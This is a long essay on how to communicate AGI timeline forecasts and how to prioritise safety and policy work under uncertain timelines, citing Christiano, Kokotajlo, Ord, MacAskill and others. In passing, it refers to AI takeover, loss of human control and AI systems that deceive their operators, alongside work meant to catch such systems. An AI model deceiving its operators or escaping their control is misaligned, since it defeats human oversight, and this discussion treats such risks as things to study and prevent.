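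There is little sign that the date itself changed anyone's mind. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill came out a week after the briefing, but Sanders had organised the briefing and hardly needed persuading. Kennedy, the only Republican senator there, spoke afterwards about the danger rather than the date, describing AI that stops being a tool under human control and improves itself until it is an independent species.

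People learn even less from a named year if the speaker doesn't make clear what will have happened by then. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks done by lawyers, accountants and other people who work at computers. *AI's superintelligence gamble* asks whether he meant that AI would be able to do these tasks or that businesses across the rich world would be using it to do them. A lawyer deciding whether to retrain needs to know which he meant.

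### A probability with a deadline

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano's estimate of about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Christiano also said that the risk over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%. He thinks it is significantly higher than 10% if developers move at full speed without precautions that would significantly slow them.

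Anyone can roughly check whether these numbers are consistent. Multiplying one third by Christiano's 50% chance of AI takeover if nobody holds back gives about 17%, which is indeed significantly more than 10%. The check is crude, because a takeover might come after the year ends, but it would be impossible if the warning were only "superintelligence is coming next year".

Giving a probability supports precautions, such as insurance, against things that probably won't happen. It also helps people who disagree about the future agree on what to do. In the podcast conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discuss the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

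Erdil and the other guest would have sounded like opponents if each had named a year, since Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, had expected a debate, but the two agreed that either of their probabilities is high enough for society to need a sensible plan. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that people usually treat timelines as a contest, joining the short or the long side and gloating when new evidence favours it, and that this is the wrong frame for most of us.

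The weakness of probabilities is that other people drop them, along with any conditions attached, when they repeat a warning. Patel opened the conversation by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he doesn't think we will probably all be dead in a couple of years, but he does think people will probably lose control of AI in that time unless the companies slow down substantially. Patel knows this subject well, so a reporter who is new to it will probably make worse mistakes. The missing condition matters as much as the missing number, because from it an audience can learn what could still be done.

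### An outcome without a date

The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on a date. In an interview introduced by The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, Nate Soares argues that the leading companies are on track to build machines smarter than any human at all mental tasks, and that humanity probably ends if they succeed. He and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, think an outcome can be predictable even when its timing isn't. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing on which move. If superintelligence would kill everyone, that is as good a reason not to build it in 2045 as in 2028.

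There is a record of many beginners losing to grandmasters, but none of anyone facing a superintelligence. Gary Marcus and other critics doubt the predicted outcome, whatever the date. A warning without a date at least keeps the argument on whether that outcome will happen, which is the book's subject.

Soares could give a date without contradicting the book. If he told an audience that superintelligence was six to eighteen months away, he would be adding a claim to one he considers much more certain. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms also allowed that a breakthrough could be foreseen a year or two ahead, and eighteen months is within that range.

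But if the eighteen months passed quietly, many listeners would think events had refuted the book, although its argument never depended on the date. Soares could limit the damage by saying at the start that a quiet eighteen months would change his mind about the timing but not about the danger, and explaining why. A sceptic would reasonably ask what would change his mind about the danger.

People can agree with an undated warning and then do nothing. Seth Herd found that many sceptics privately assume real AGI won't come in their lifetimes. If the speaker gives no date, these listeners will assume a distant one, such as 2090, and see no reason to call a senator now.

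### Elmore's case against talking about timelines

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that people who worry about AI should talk much less about timelines. She thought the risk had been too high and too close for at least two years, so it was time to work on solutions. She wants an indefinite pause on developing more powerful models until it is safe to continue, and she would want this under a wide range of timelines. She thinks people whose plans change with every new forecast should find sturdier plans.

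She also thought dates were bad for persuasion. They can frighten newcomers without helping them act, and they lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of considering the evidence behind it. She thought it was significant that forecasters almost never measure timelines in opportunities to intervene. Hinton's "maybe a year" is a rare exception, because he was estimating how long Congress had to act.

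Patel's experience partly supports her. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel admits that his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is "a wild claim". The first objection he discusses came from a reader who asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day, which has little to do with whether superintelligence would be dangerous. But he found many of the other objections interesting and compelling. Some people may also need to argue about a forecast before they will think about its implications.

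Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, made a similar case in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He argued that surveys and expert statements had already shown AGI this century to be plausible, and that people who remained unpersuaded were unlikely to be moved by slightly better evidence of the same kind. He thought the AI of 2022 was scary enough to justify serious regulation and better risk assessment without any mention of AGI. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that language and image models would improve a lot between 2020 and 2022, but this had not helped them prepare very much.

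Brundage made an exception for extreme differences, such as AGI in one year or in a hundred. That exception matters more now than in 2022. Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance within a year, while the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is 2050 for AGI under a strict definition. A policy that makes sense if AGI arrives in 2050 may be useless if superintelligence arrives within a year.

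One reply to Elmore was that she was thinking of people who had read about AI for years. Most people, including most of those who could make the most important decisions, don't expect extremely powerful AI within the decade, and careful forecasts had already made some governments pay attention. A specific forecast might also help people who vaguely feel that disaster is inevitable. Elmore answered that politicians will be more receptive once voters are worried, and that she doesn't think timelines are a great way to convince either group.

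Officials need dates to know whether a decision will fall within their own term. Members of Congress who hear only that AI is dangerous can leave the problem to the next Congress. The House elected in November 2026 sits until January 2029, when Donald Trump's term also ends. So when Erdil and Kokotajlo estimate the chances of an intelligence explosion before 2029, they are also telling new House members how likely it is to happen before their term ends.

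The case for a pause also depends more on timelines than Elmore suggests. Erdil wants a plan as much as Kokotajlo does but thinks it is too early to pause. Christiano wants a pause now, and says the top priority is to understand whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. People who already want a pause may not need a forecast, but someone in Erdil's position might come to support one if AI research were about to be automated.

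### Clark's dilemma

In *Import AI 405* (March 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the difficulty of warning officials about powerful AI. He wanted to be more open about his belief that it would arrive soon, "likely during this Presidential Administration". Until then he had recommended only policies that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived, such as independent testing of AI systems and better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

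One stronger option was to talk loudly about specific misuses of AI, and perhaps demonstrate them, so that policymakers noticed in time. If the harm did not occur, the speaker would look alarmist and officials would be less sensitive to later risks. A demonstration could also inspire someone to try the misuse. Clark did not claim to have an answer, but he called for a larger conversation in which people like him were honest about the tradeoffs.

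A critic of Anthropic later quoted part of the essay as if Clark were simply worried that safety measures would be annoying and slow down progress. Others quoted the surrounding paragraphs and pointed out that he seemed to be talking himself into taking stronger measures more seriously. Even a careful discussion of both timelines can be misrepresented when someone quotes only part of it.

Whether a dramatic warning is worth giving depends on how soon the person expects the harm. Suppose the warning does 10 units of good if the harm appears within two years, and 5 units of damage if it doesn't, because officials ignore the next warning. If *p* is the chance that the harm appears in that time, the warning is worth giving when 10*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), so when *p* is above one third. With these numbers, someone who puts the chance at 50% should give the warning, and someone who puts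 it at 10% should speak more calmly.

Short timelines also make the damage from a false alarm look smaller, because they leave time for fewer later warnings that officials might ignore. This reasoning is dangerous for people whose timelines are too short, because they will overestimate the chance of harm and underestimate the damage from a false alarm. They will therefore be most willing to dramatise the risk when they have the most trust to lose. How much trust they lose depends on how certain they sounded, as the last section explained.

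Since the summer of 2026, speakers have had less need to invent a demonstration. Hinton called the attack on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl". Pragya reports in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* that Representative Ted Lieu saw it as proof of how quickly imagined risks can become real. Officials can investigate the attack whatever they think of forecasts. But they can also find out how little damage it did, so comparing it to a nuclear disaster could itself desensitise them.

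### Events to watch for

A speaker can describe what people would see if very powerful AI were close, instead of naming a date. Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their conversation with predictions for 2027 that listeners can check for themselves. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online video game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year.

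This way of speaking suits laws that take effect when a particular event occurs. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down systems that pose serious risks. A legislator who expects AGI in 2050 could still vote for it. Congress could then decide separately which events would require a company to use that ability.

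The easiest events to see may not be the most important. Anyone can recognise a robot folding laundry, but people can learn little from it about whether AI can improve itself. They could learn much more from the automation of AI research, but that happens inside companies, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about it. A warning that relies on such an event is useful to the public only if somebody independent has the right to investigate and report what they find.

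The event could also come too late. If automated research led to superintelligence within months, Congress would have to move much faster than it has with the AI Kill Switch Act, which, when Hinton visited, had been in committee since July. Legislators would need to agree on the response beforehand. They would also need to define the event precisely, or they could spend those months arguing over whether it had happened. People already argue over whether AGI has arrived, and Elmore thought in 2025 that it was "basically" here.

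### One forecast for three listeners

Anna, the imaginary forecaster from the first section, gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. Suppose she also worries that nobody will be able to control it. She could warn a relative, a journalist or a newly elected member of the House in any of the following ways.

| | To a relative | To a journalist | To a legislator |
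|---|---|---|---|
| A year | "AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2030." | "I expect AGI in 2030." | "You need a law in place before 2030." |
| A probability | "It's a coin flip whether AI can do most office jobs by the end of 2030." | "AGI is as likely to come after 2030 as before the end of it." | "I see a one in five chance of AGI in your first year in office, and an even chance by the end of 2030." |
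| No date | "Companies are trying to build AI that's smarter than all of us, and I don't think they know how to control it." | "Nobody has shown how to control AI that is smarter than people, so nobody should build it yet." | "Make companies show that they can control this kind of AI before they build it." |
| Events | "If AI companies stop needing human researchers, I'll be a lot more worried." | "Ask the companies how much of their research AI now does without people." | "Make companies report when AI does most of their research, and decide now what happens next." |

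The sentences that name only a year will be the easiest to repeat, but they misrepresent Anna, because she thinks AGI is as likely as not to take longer. When she talks to the journalist, she should put the year and the even chance of a longer wait into one short sentence, so that it is harder to quote one without the other. She should also define AGI, or the journalist may choose a definition for her.

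When warning a relative, Anna could start without a date. Whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2035 makes little difference to what most relatives do this month, and nearer dates didn't make people more worried in Menon and Zhang's experiment. But the timing matters if the relative is about to borrow money for a long degree. Anna should then mention the 50% odds, including the half of cases in which the degree still pays off.

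The legislator needs both the probability and the events. The probability shows that the problem could arrive during this term, and a law can be tied to the events in case Anna's dates are wrong. Nobody has tested these twelve sentences against each other, so this advice is a judgement. Whichever version Anna starts with, someone will probably ask her when she thinks it will happen. She should then give her real probabilities, because refusing to answer sounds evasive.

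## What work is worth doing if only a few years may remain?

Someone who thinks AGI may be two years away would usually be wrong to work only on projects that will pay off within two years, because AGI may take longer, and some of the most useful work for that case has to start early. It makes more sense to weigh each scenario by how likely it is and how much good the person could do in it.

### Probability times leverage

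Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. The value of preparing for a timeline is its probability multiplied by its leverage. An unlikely timeline can therefore deserve more work than a likely one if a few people could do much more to change its outcome.

Anna, the imaginary forecaster, gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose she also gives it a 45% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2035, and a 35% chance of arriving later. She guesses that an hour of her work would do 2 units of good in the first case, 1 unit in the second, and half a unit in the third.

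| AGI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 20% | 2 | 0.40 |
| 2028–2035 | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Later | 35% | 0.5 | 0.175 |

Preparing for 2028 to 2035 is worth slightly more. If Anna raised her estimate of leverage for 2027 from 2 to 3, preparing for that year would be worth 0.60, well above the value for the later years. The two are equal at a leverage of 2.25, and nobody can estimate leverage that precisely, so the calculation can't settle a close case. But two people can use it to find out why they disagree. They may have different timelines, or they may agree on the timelines and disagree about how much anyone could still do by 2027.

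Anna also has to choose a project rather than a scenario, and most projects do some good in several scenarios. Suppose a fast project has a leverage of 2 if AGI arrives by the end of 2027, 0.8 if it arrives from 2028 to 2035, and 0.2 if it arrives later. Its total value is 0.40 + 0.36 + 0.07, or 0.83. A slow project with leverages of 0.2, 1 and 0.5 in the same three scenarios is worth about 0.67. Anna should choose the fast project, even though 2028 to 2035 is the most valuable period to prepare for. If the fast project did no good when AGI arrived after 2027, it would be worth only 0.40, and she should choose the slow one.

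### The case for assuming that AGI is close

If AGI arrives in 2027, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each of them will matter more. If it arrives in 2045, governments and universities will have had two decades to join in. The near future is also easier to plan for. Someone preparing for 2027 knows who the US president is, which companies lead and roughly how their models work. Much of that knowledge will be out of date by 2035.

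Oscar Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people who think AI will probably turn out fine may still think it would go badly if it came very soon. Suppose Anna puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if AGI arrives by the end of 2027, 10% if it arrives by 2035 and 4% if it comes later. Given how likely she thinks each of these is, her overall risk is about 14%, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that AGI arrives by the end of 2027. It could therefore make sense for her to work on short timelines, although she thinks AGI will probably take longer. Someone who expects disaster in almost every case could have reason to work on long timelines instead, because most of the chance of a good outcome comes from them.

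It's easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round. Suppose 100 researchers know that AGI will arrive in either five years or ten, with equal odds. If half of them prepare for each date, the early date gets 250 years of work. If AGI doesn't arrive then, all 100 prepare for the later date, which gets 750 years in total. To give both dates the same amount, everyone would have to start with the early one.

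But this example treats all years of work as interchangeable. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate, starting in year five is too late, however many people help.

### MacAskill and Taylor's case for later dates

William MacAskill, the philosopher who bet on explosive economic growth, and his colleague Mia Taylor present the opposing case in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

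If AI that transforms the world arrives by 2027, they think one of today's leading American companies will very likely have built it. Governments will have no binding agreement about it, and safety groups will have more money than they can usefully spend in the time left. By 2035, China could be ahead, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and people will have had a decade to get used to AI like today's. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower too, leaving more time to use human-level AI to make its successors safe.

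MacAskill and Taylor accept that short timelines are neglected and dangerous, but point out that money, staff and knowledge can all grow. They estimate that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year. According to a footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, they base this on the number of people between 2015 and 2020 and the money committed between 2015 and 2021, excluding funds from the crypto exchange FTX. At those rates, resources would grow between twofold and sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Growth that fast may not last, and if AI risk falls because governments have started to deal with it, there will also be less work left to spend the extra resources on.

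Their more original argument is that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, which humanity could still ruin in other ways. To estimate that future's value, they multiplied four probabilities. Each assumes no AI takeover and that the things in the rows above it went well. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
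|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can cooperate with people who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
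| Value of the future, as the note reports it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both think the future goes best if AI automates its own research around 2035. If that happens sooner, a handful of people are more likely to use AI to seize power. If it happens later, China is more likely to gain a decisive lead, and both put the chance of extreme concentration of power in that case at about 50%. Much of the argument against 2045 depends on this guess about Chinese politics. Also, Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14 as stated, which cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%.

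The two agree on the best date, but Taylor's totals are three to five times MacAskill's. They call several of the inputs "illegible guesses" and say that 2027 could easily have ranked first if they had made their estimates on a different day. The method is more useful than the numbers, and anyone who claims that short timelines offer more leverage should say what they expect to happen once a takeover has been prevented.

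On these figures, the future is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. A person has more leverage with the earlier date only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more in 2027 than in 2035. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035, for example, would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

How likely each date is can matter more than any of this, but MacAskill and Taylor deliberately left it out. Anna thinks AGI is 2.25 times as likely to arrive in 2028–2035 as by the end of 2027. Focusing on 2027 would make sense for her only if she expected to reduce the risk about three times as much then. But suppose the evidence of November 2026 convinced someone to give 60% to 2027 and 30% to 2028–2035. Focusing on 2027 could make sense for that person even if they expected to reduce the risk only about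 three quarters as much then.

Their advice also depends on a person's role and goals. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who want to prevent a takeover, and can start at once, should probably focus on short timelines. They think donors should focus on dates closer to 2035, because new organisations can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year and donors might later be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers. They say people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for 2045, when they think humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

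### How far to lean towards an early date

Delaney thinks the reasons to plan for short timelines are a bit stronger overall. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. For Anna, that is around the end of 2028, two years before her median. He admits this is very simplistic, and that in theory people should count the effects of their work under every timeline. He also thinks people should specialise. Someone in a key government job should plan for very early dates and a high-school student for later ones, even if they agree on the probabilities.

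Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, worries that people in AI safety may already lean too far towards early dates for world-transforming AI. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that everyone should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates because experts disagree so much. His median for its arrival is 2038, with a 10% chance that it comes within about 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100.

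Ord gives the example of writing another book, which he thinks would take about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives before then at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding an organisation or a research field can also take years and then do far more good than anything quicker. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

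He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared that AGI was too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. He also helped to found Giving What We Can, which in 17 years has grown to more than 10,000 members who pledge to donate part of their income. Both are good examples of what slow work can achieve, but we can't use them to judge whether the next five-year project will finish in time. AGI hasn't arrived, so everyone who has bet on having five more years has so far been right. With Anna's probabilities, a book that takes until the end of 2030 keeps only about half its value.

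A commenter agreed with Ord that people should consider a wide range of dates but thought most should still focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. They argued that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AGI takes longer, while long-term work transfers less well if AGI arrives sooner.

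That claim about transfer may matter more than the probabilities, since the ranking of Anna's two projects depended on it. It probably holds for a method of catching AI systems that deceive their operators, which researchers could adapt to later models. It is less likely to hold for a plan built around particular officials, who may have left by 2029. The commenter conceded that an argument like MacAskill and Taylor's could change the answer, if much of the work should aim to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover.

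Another commenter disputed Ord's belief that the field already hedges against early AGI. In the commenter's experience, people who research problems other than alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AGI came soon.

Donors tend to agree with each other. If they all rank projects the same way and fund only the top few, slow projects get nothing, even when the first million dollars for a slow project would do more good than the hundredth million for a fast one. A donor who accepts that AGI is probably close could therefore still do best by funding a slow project that other donors have ignored.

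### Which work gains and which loses

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table of activities and timelines. The ratings below are a rough attempt at one, based mostly on what Delaney, MacAskill and Taylor say about each kind of work.

| Work | AGI by the end of 2027 | AGI around 2035 | AGI around 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and policy work inside today's leading AI companies | High | Medium | Low |
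| Detailed plans that use existing techniques | High | Medium | Low |
| US government policy | Medium | High | Medium |
| Broad public campaigns | Low to medium | High | High |
| Training students with no experience | Low | High | High |
| Books, new research fields and long studies | Low | High | High |
| Building up AI safety research in China | Low | Medium | High |

Short timelines most favor work inside AI companies, because employees can change a model or a safety rule without waiting for a law. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a planning guide from December 2024, advises people to join the few places that will have influence. It tells outside researchers to multiply the importance of their research by the chance that a company will use it. An outsider's idea that would do 10 units of good but has a 5% chance of adoption is worth 0.5 units. If an employee's idea would do only 2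 units of good but has a 50% chance of adoption, it is worth 1 unit, twice as much. But joining a company may also speed up the AI race.

The guide argues that people who expect AGI soon should do only the research that has to be done before it arrives, since AGI can do the rest. Research into whether humans can trust an AI to take over safety research clearly has to come first. A large engineering project that AI could finish in a week in 2028 may not be worth starting now, but this reasoning fails if the AI is untrustworthy or nobody gives it the job.

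Work on government policy is useful on nearly every timeline, but the most useful kind depends on how long the timeline is. MacAskill and Taylor think supporting candidates for state or junior national office suits longer timelines, because the candidates need years to reach more powerful positions. On a short timeline, it is more useful to have a detailed proposal ready when politicians want one.

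Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 contains several such proposals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he suggested independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. He also wants the government to be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that large companies could afford these rules and start-ups could not. People who expect AGI in 2028 could usefully work now on a version of the rules that addresses his objection, because there may not be time to draft one after the next serious incident.

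#### Training newcomers

Timelines affect the value of recruitment and training. In 2014, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. Ord wrote for the Global Priorities Project that year that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much then as later, because people could easily choose the wrong problem. He thought an hour spent building the movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. He recommended spending more of the next decade on growth, skills and strategy, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until after that.

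If AGI arrives in 2028, Ord's plan will have left only about four of its fourteen years for direct work. He allowed for some early research to guide the movement and attract people to it, and the plan was reasonable given the forecasts of the time. But the same reasoning now favours direct work for anyone who expects AGI in 2028, because the problems are close enough to see clearly and a new recruit has little time to become useful or recruit anyone else.

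*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* estimates that a very junior student needs at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research, even though early research experience can save about a year. A student who starts in December 2026 would be ready around the end of 2029, and Anna thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The estimate comes from an organiser at the University of Chicago who gives short timelines a much lower probability than most organisers do and admits to being biased in favour of training such students.

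In March 2025, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advised organisers to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. One person replied that people without much experience have often produced some of the best work, so undergraduates may be the better choice. Another regretted much of the time they had spent starting a university club, because they could have spent it building skills for direct work.

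The same guide advises organisers to write down how their group works and find successors early, because keeping a group running is much easier than restarting one. This takes little effort and helps prepare for a longer timeline. The organisers can leave for urgent work, and new students will still have somewhere to start if AGI takes until 2035.

#### Abandoning a slow project

People who fear that time is short can also waste it by changing plans. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. She thinks they are wrong to count only finished work. A campaign can win support every year before it peaks, and a doctoral student can organise other students long before graduating, but a book does little good until people can read it.

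### A few officials or millions of voters

Someone who wants stricter rules for AI can try to persuade a few powerful people quickly or build wide public support slowly. A private briefing can reach a senator this month, but senators retire, lose elections and change their minds. A public campaign may take years to influence Congress, but the support it builds can outlast any one politician.

The table below gives invented probabilities that each approach leads to an important law or decision that would not have happened otherwise. The briefings lose value as officials leave, while the campaign gains supporters over time.

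| AGI arrives | Private briefings | Public campaign |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% | 1% |
| 2028–2035 | 4% | 5% |
| Later | 1% | 8% |

Two people who fully agree about politics could still choose different work because their timelines differ. With Anna's probabilities, the campaign has about a 5.3% chance of success and the briefings about 4.2%. For someone who gives 60% to 2027, 30% to 2028–2035 and 10% to later dates, the campaign has a 2.9% chance and the briefings 7.3%.

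A few powerful people were quickly persuaded to change their position in public, but they do not vote on bills, and laws have been slow to follow. Geoffrey Hinton's September briefing reached only one Republican senator. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Congress had passed no new laws, although the heads of several leading companies had backed the general idea.

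The companies have moved faster. Amodei said Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule for its most advanced models and delayed an early stage of training its next model by six weeks. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. We can't tell whether staff pressure caused the delays. But someone could plausibly persuade a few thousand employees within months, and their employers need them. Still, a company can reverse a voluntary delay as soon as a competitor pulls ahead.

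Much of the public was already worried about AI by late 2026, so the slow approach, a public campaign, no longer has to begin by explaining that AI could be dangerous. Getting people to act is harder, since very few participants signed the petition in the experiment described earlier. A campaign that got worried voters to call their representatives before a particular vote could work within a few months. That would raise the public campaign's value in 2027 above the 1% in the example.

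Campaigners disagree about whether asking for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one later. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a pause would matter most when AI is improving very quickly, and that campaigners might use up their support before then. Elmore thinks trying to pick the perfect moment is too clever. She wants people to know about the idea before a serious incident happens, so that when one does, they already see a pause as a way to prevent another. Another participant in the debate cited research finding that US presidents who win one fight in Congress have an easier time winning the next.

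The summer of 2026 partly tested Elmore's hope that the idea of a pause would be ready when an incident came. The idea was ready after the attack on Hugging Face, when AI company employees asked for the means to slow down and a bill in Congress included a pause. But nothing became law, and nobody can know whether years of earlier campaigning helped the proposal or made it easier to dismiss.

Shulman's worry also applies less to people with short timelines. If AI may automate its own research next year, there may be no better time later to make the strongest demands. Someone who expects that to happen in 2040 has more reason to wait.

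Another argument against public campaigns when timelines are short was that they might sooner draw governments into the race to build advanced AI. That argument is much weaker now because the American and Chinese governments already treat advanced AI as strategically important.

A short timeline also affects which politicians to persuade. Donald Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats can't override him without Republican votes. For someone who expects AGI before then, a Republican senator who is undecided about AI is therefore worth far more time than another supportive Democrat. Delaney mentions the opposite approach of preparing for the next administration, which may be better if Trump's is unusually unlikely to listen, but helps only on longer timelines.

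University campaigns could make it harder to win over Republicans. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* warned that AI safety risked looking like a left-wing cause, and that successful activism on mostly left-leaning campuses could strengthen that impression. It advised groups to present AI safety as a bipartisan concern. A campaign in a Republican district might do more to help pass a law that has to pass before 2029.

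Private persuasion and public support also help each other. Another private meeting would do little to sway a member of Congress who privately praised Nate Soares's book but fears the voters, whereas a few hundred calls from constituents might change what that member says in public. Someone with a small budget and a short timeline could identify such politicians and organise the calls in their districts.

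### A three-year plan, two years on

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* is useful because its author wrote down what they expected to happen each year, and two of the three years have nearly passed. In December 2024, the author's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2027. They defined AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. Its advice also drew on workshops with around 50 people.

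| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| High benchmark scores and growing public attention in 2025 | The author later called the predictions fairly well calibrated, but found that some were too high |
| AI agents competently do coding tasks that take days by the end of 2026 | Uncertain; in May, METR measured 3.1 hours at 80% reliability, but newer models have since come out |
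| Staff at the leading companies are deeply alarmed by the end of 2026 | Largely right |
| The US government takes control of the companies in late 2026, almost to the point of nationalising them | Wrong so far |
| From 2027, AI agents make up most of a leading company's workforce | Still open |
| AGI exists by the end of 2027 | Still open, though the author now expects it later |

The plan predicted the mood inside AI companies much better than it predicted the government's response. It assumed that officials would see AI as decisive for national power and therefore take control. The Trump administration does see AI as a race it must win, but it has relied on a voluntary agreement and left the companies to run themselves. On 30 October, Ackerman (2026) was still arguing for public ownership, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

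This mistake led the author to expect that AI research would require security clearances, so the plan told readers to avoid drugs, debt and unnecessary foreign contacts. Avoiding debt is sensible anyway, but a researcher who neglected colleagues in China for this reason has so far gained nothing from it. Keeping up those contacts would also have been valuable on a longer timeline, when China is more likely to lead. The plan also recommended preparing detailed proposals for a government takeover before there was political will for one. Those proposals could still be useful, since politicians are now looking for ways to control the companies.

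The author also underestimated outsiders, leaving the AI safety community off the list of important players because people outside the companies without much money or standing were expected to have little influence. But METR's independent assessment of Anthropic changed many forecasts in November, and Amodei has committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. METR has standing and access that most outsiders lack, though, so the author was right that an unknown researcher with a good idea would struggle to get a company to use it.

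In February 2026, the author moved their median for AGI to the end of 2029 because progress in 2025 had affected the real world less than they expected. They still endorsed their recommendations, most of which make sense with the later date too. People lose little by applying directly for the job they want instead of spending a year gaining credentials for it, or by keeping a plan for each of the next few years. The advice to discount long-term projects is riskier. A reader who gave up a four-year project in December 2024 because they expected AGI in 2027 could, by the author's new median, have finished it a year before AGI arrived.

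By November, the original date looked more plausible again. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Someone who planned around the author's median would have switched from 2027 to 2029, and might now be wondering whether to switch back. Someone who had given both dates substantial probability from the start could have kept the same project throughout.

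## What does urgency do to judgement and to private life?

Some people with short timelines have stopped saving for retirement, put off having children or lived apart from their families for work. Others with equally alarming forecasts have hardly changed anything. Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to talk about their decisions, so it shows what kinds of decisions people make but not how common they are. Some of these decisions are easy to reverse if the forecast is wrong, and others are permanent.

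### Six researchers and their pensions

In late November 2026, Business Insider reported how six AI safety researchers handle their money. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and the Swedish Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* summarise their answers.

| Researcher | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
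| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid in nothing for about ten years |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% within a few years | Saves more than before |
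| Andreas Kirsch | Extinction is possible, but regulation could prevent it | Has changed nothing |

Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic of the six, saves as much as he can because he sees a 0.1% chance of survival and would rather not be poor if it happens. His estimate covers a hundred years, so he may well reach retirement before the disaster he expects. That is a stronger reason to save, since a 0.1% chance alone would justify saving almost nothing.

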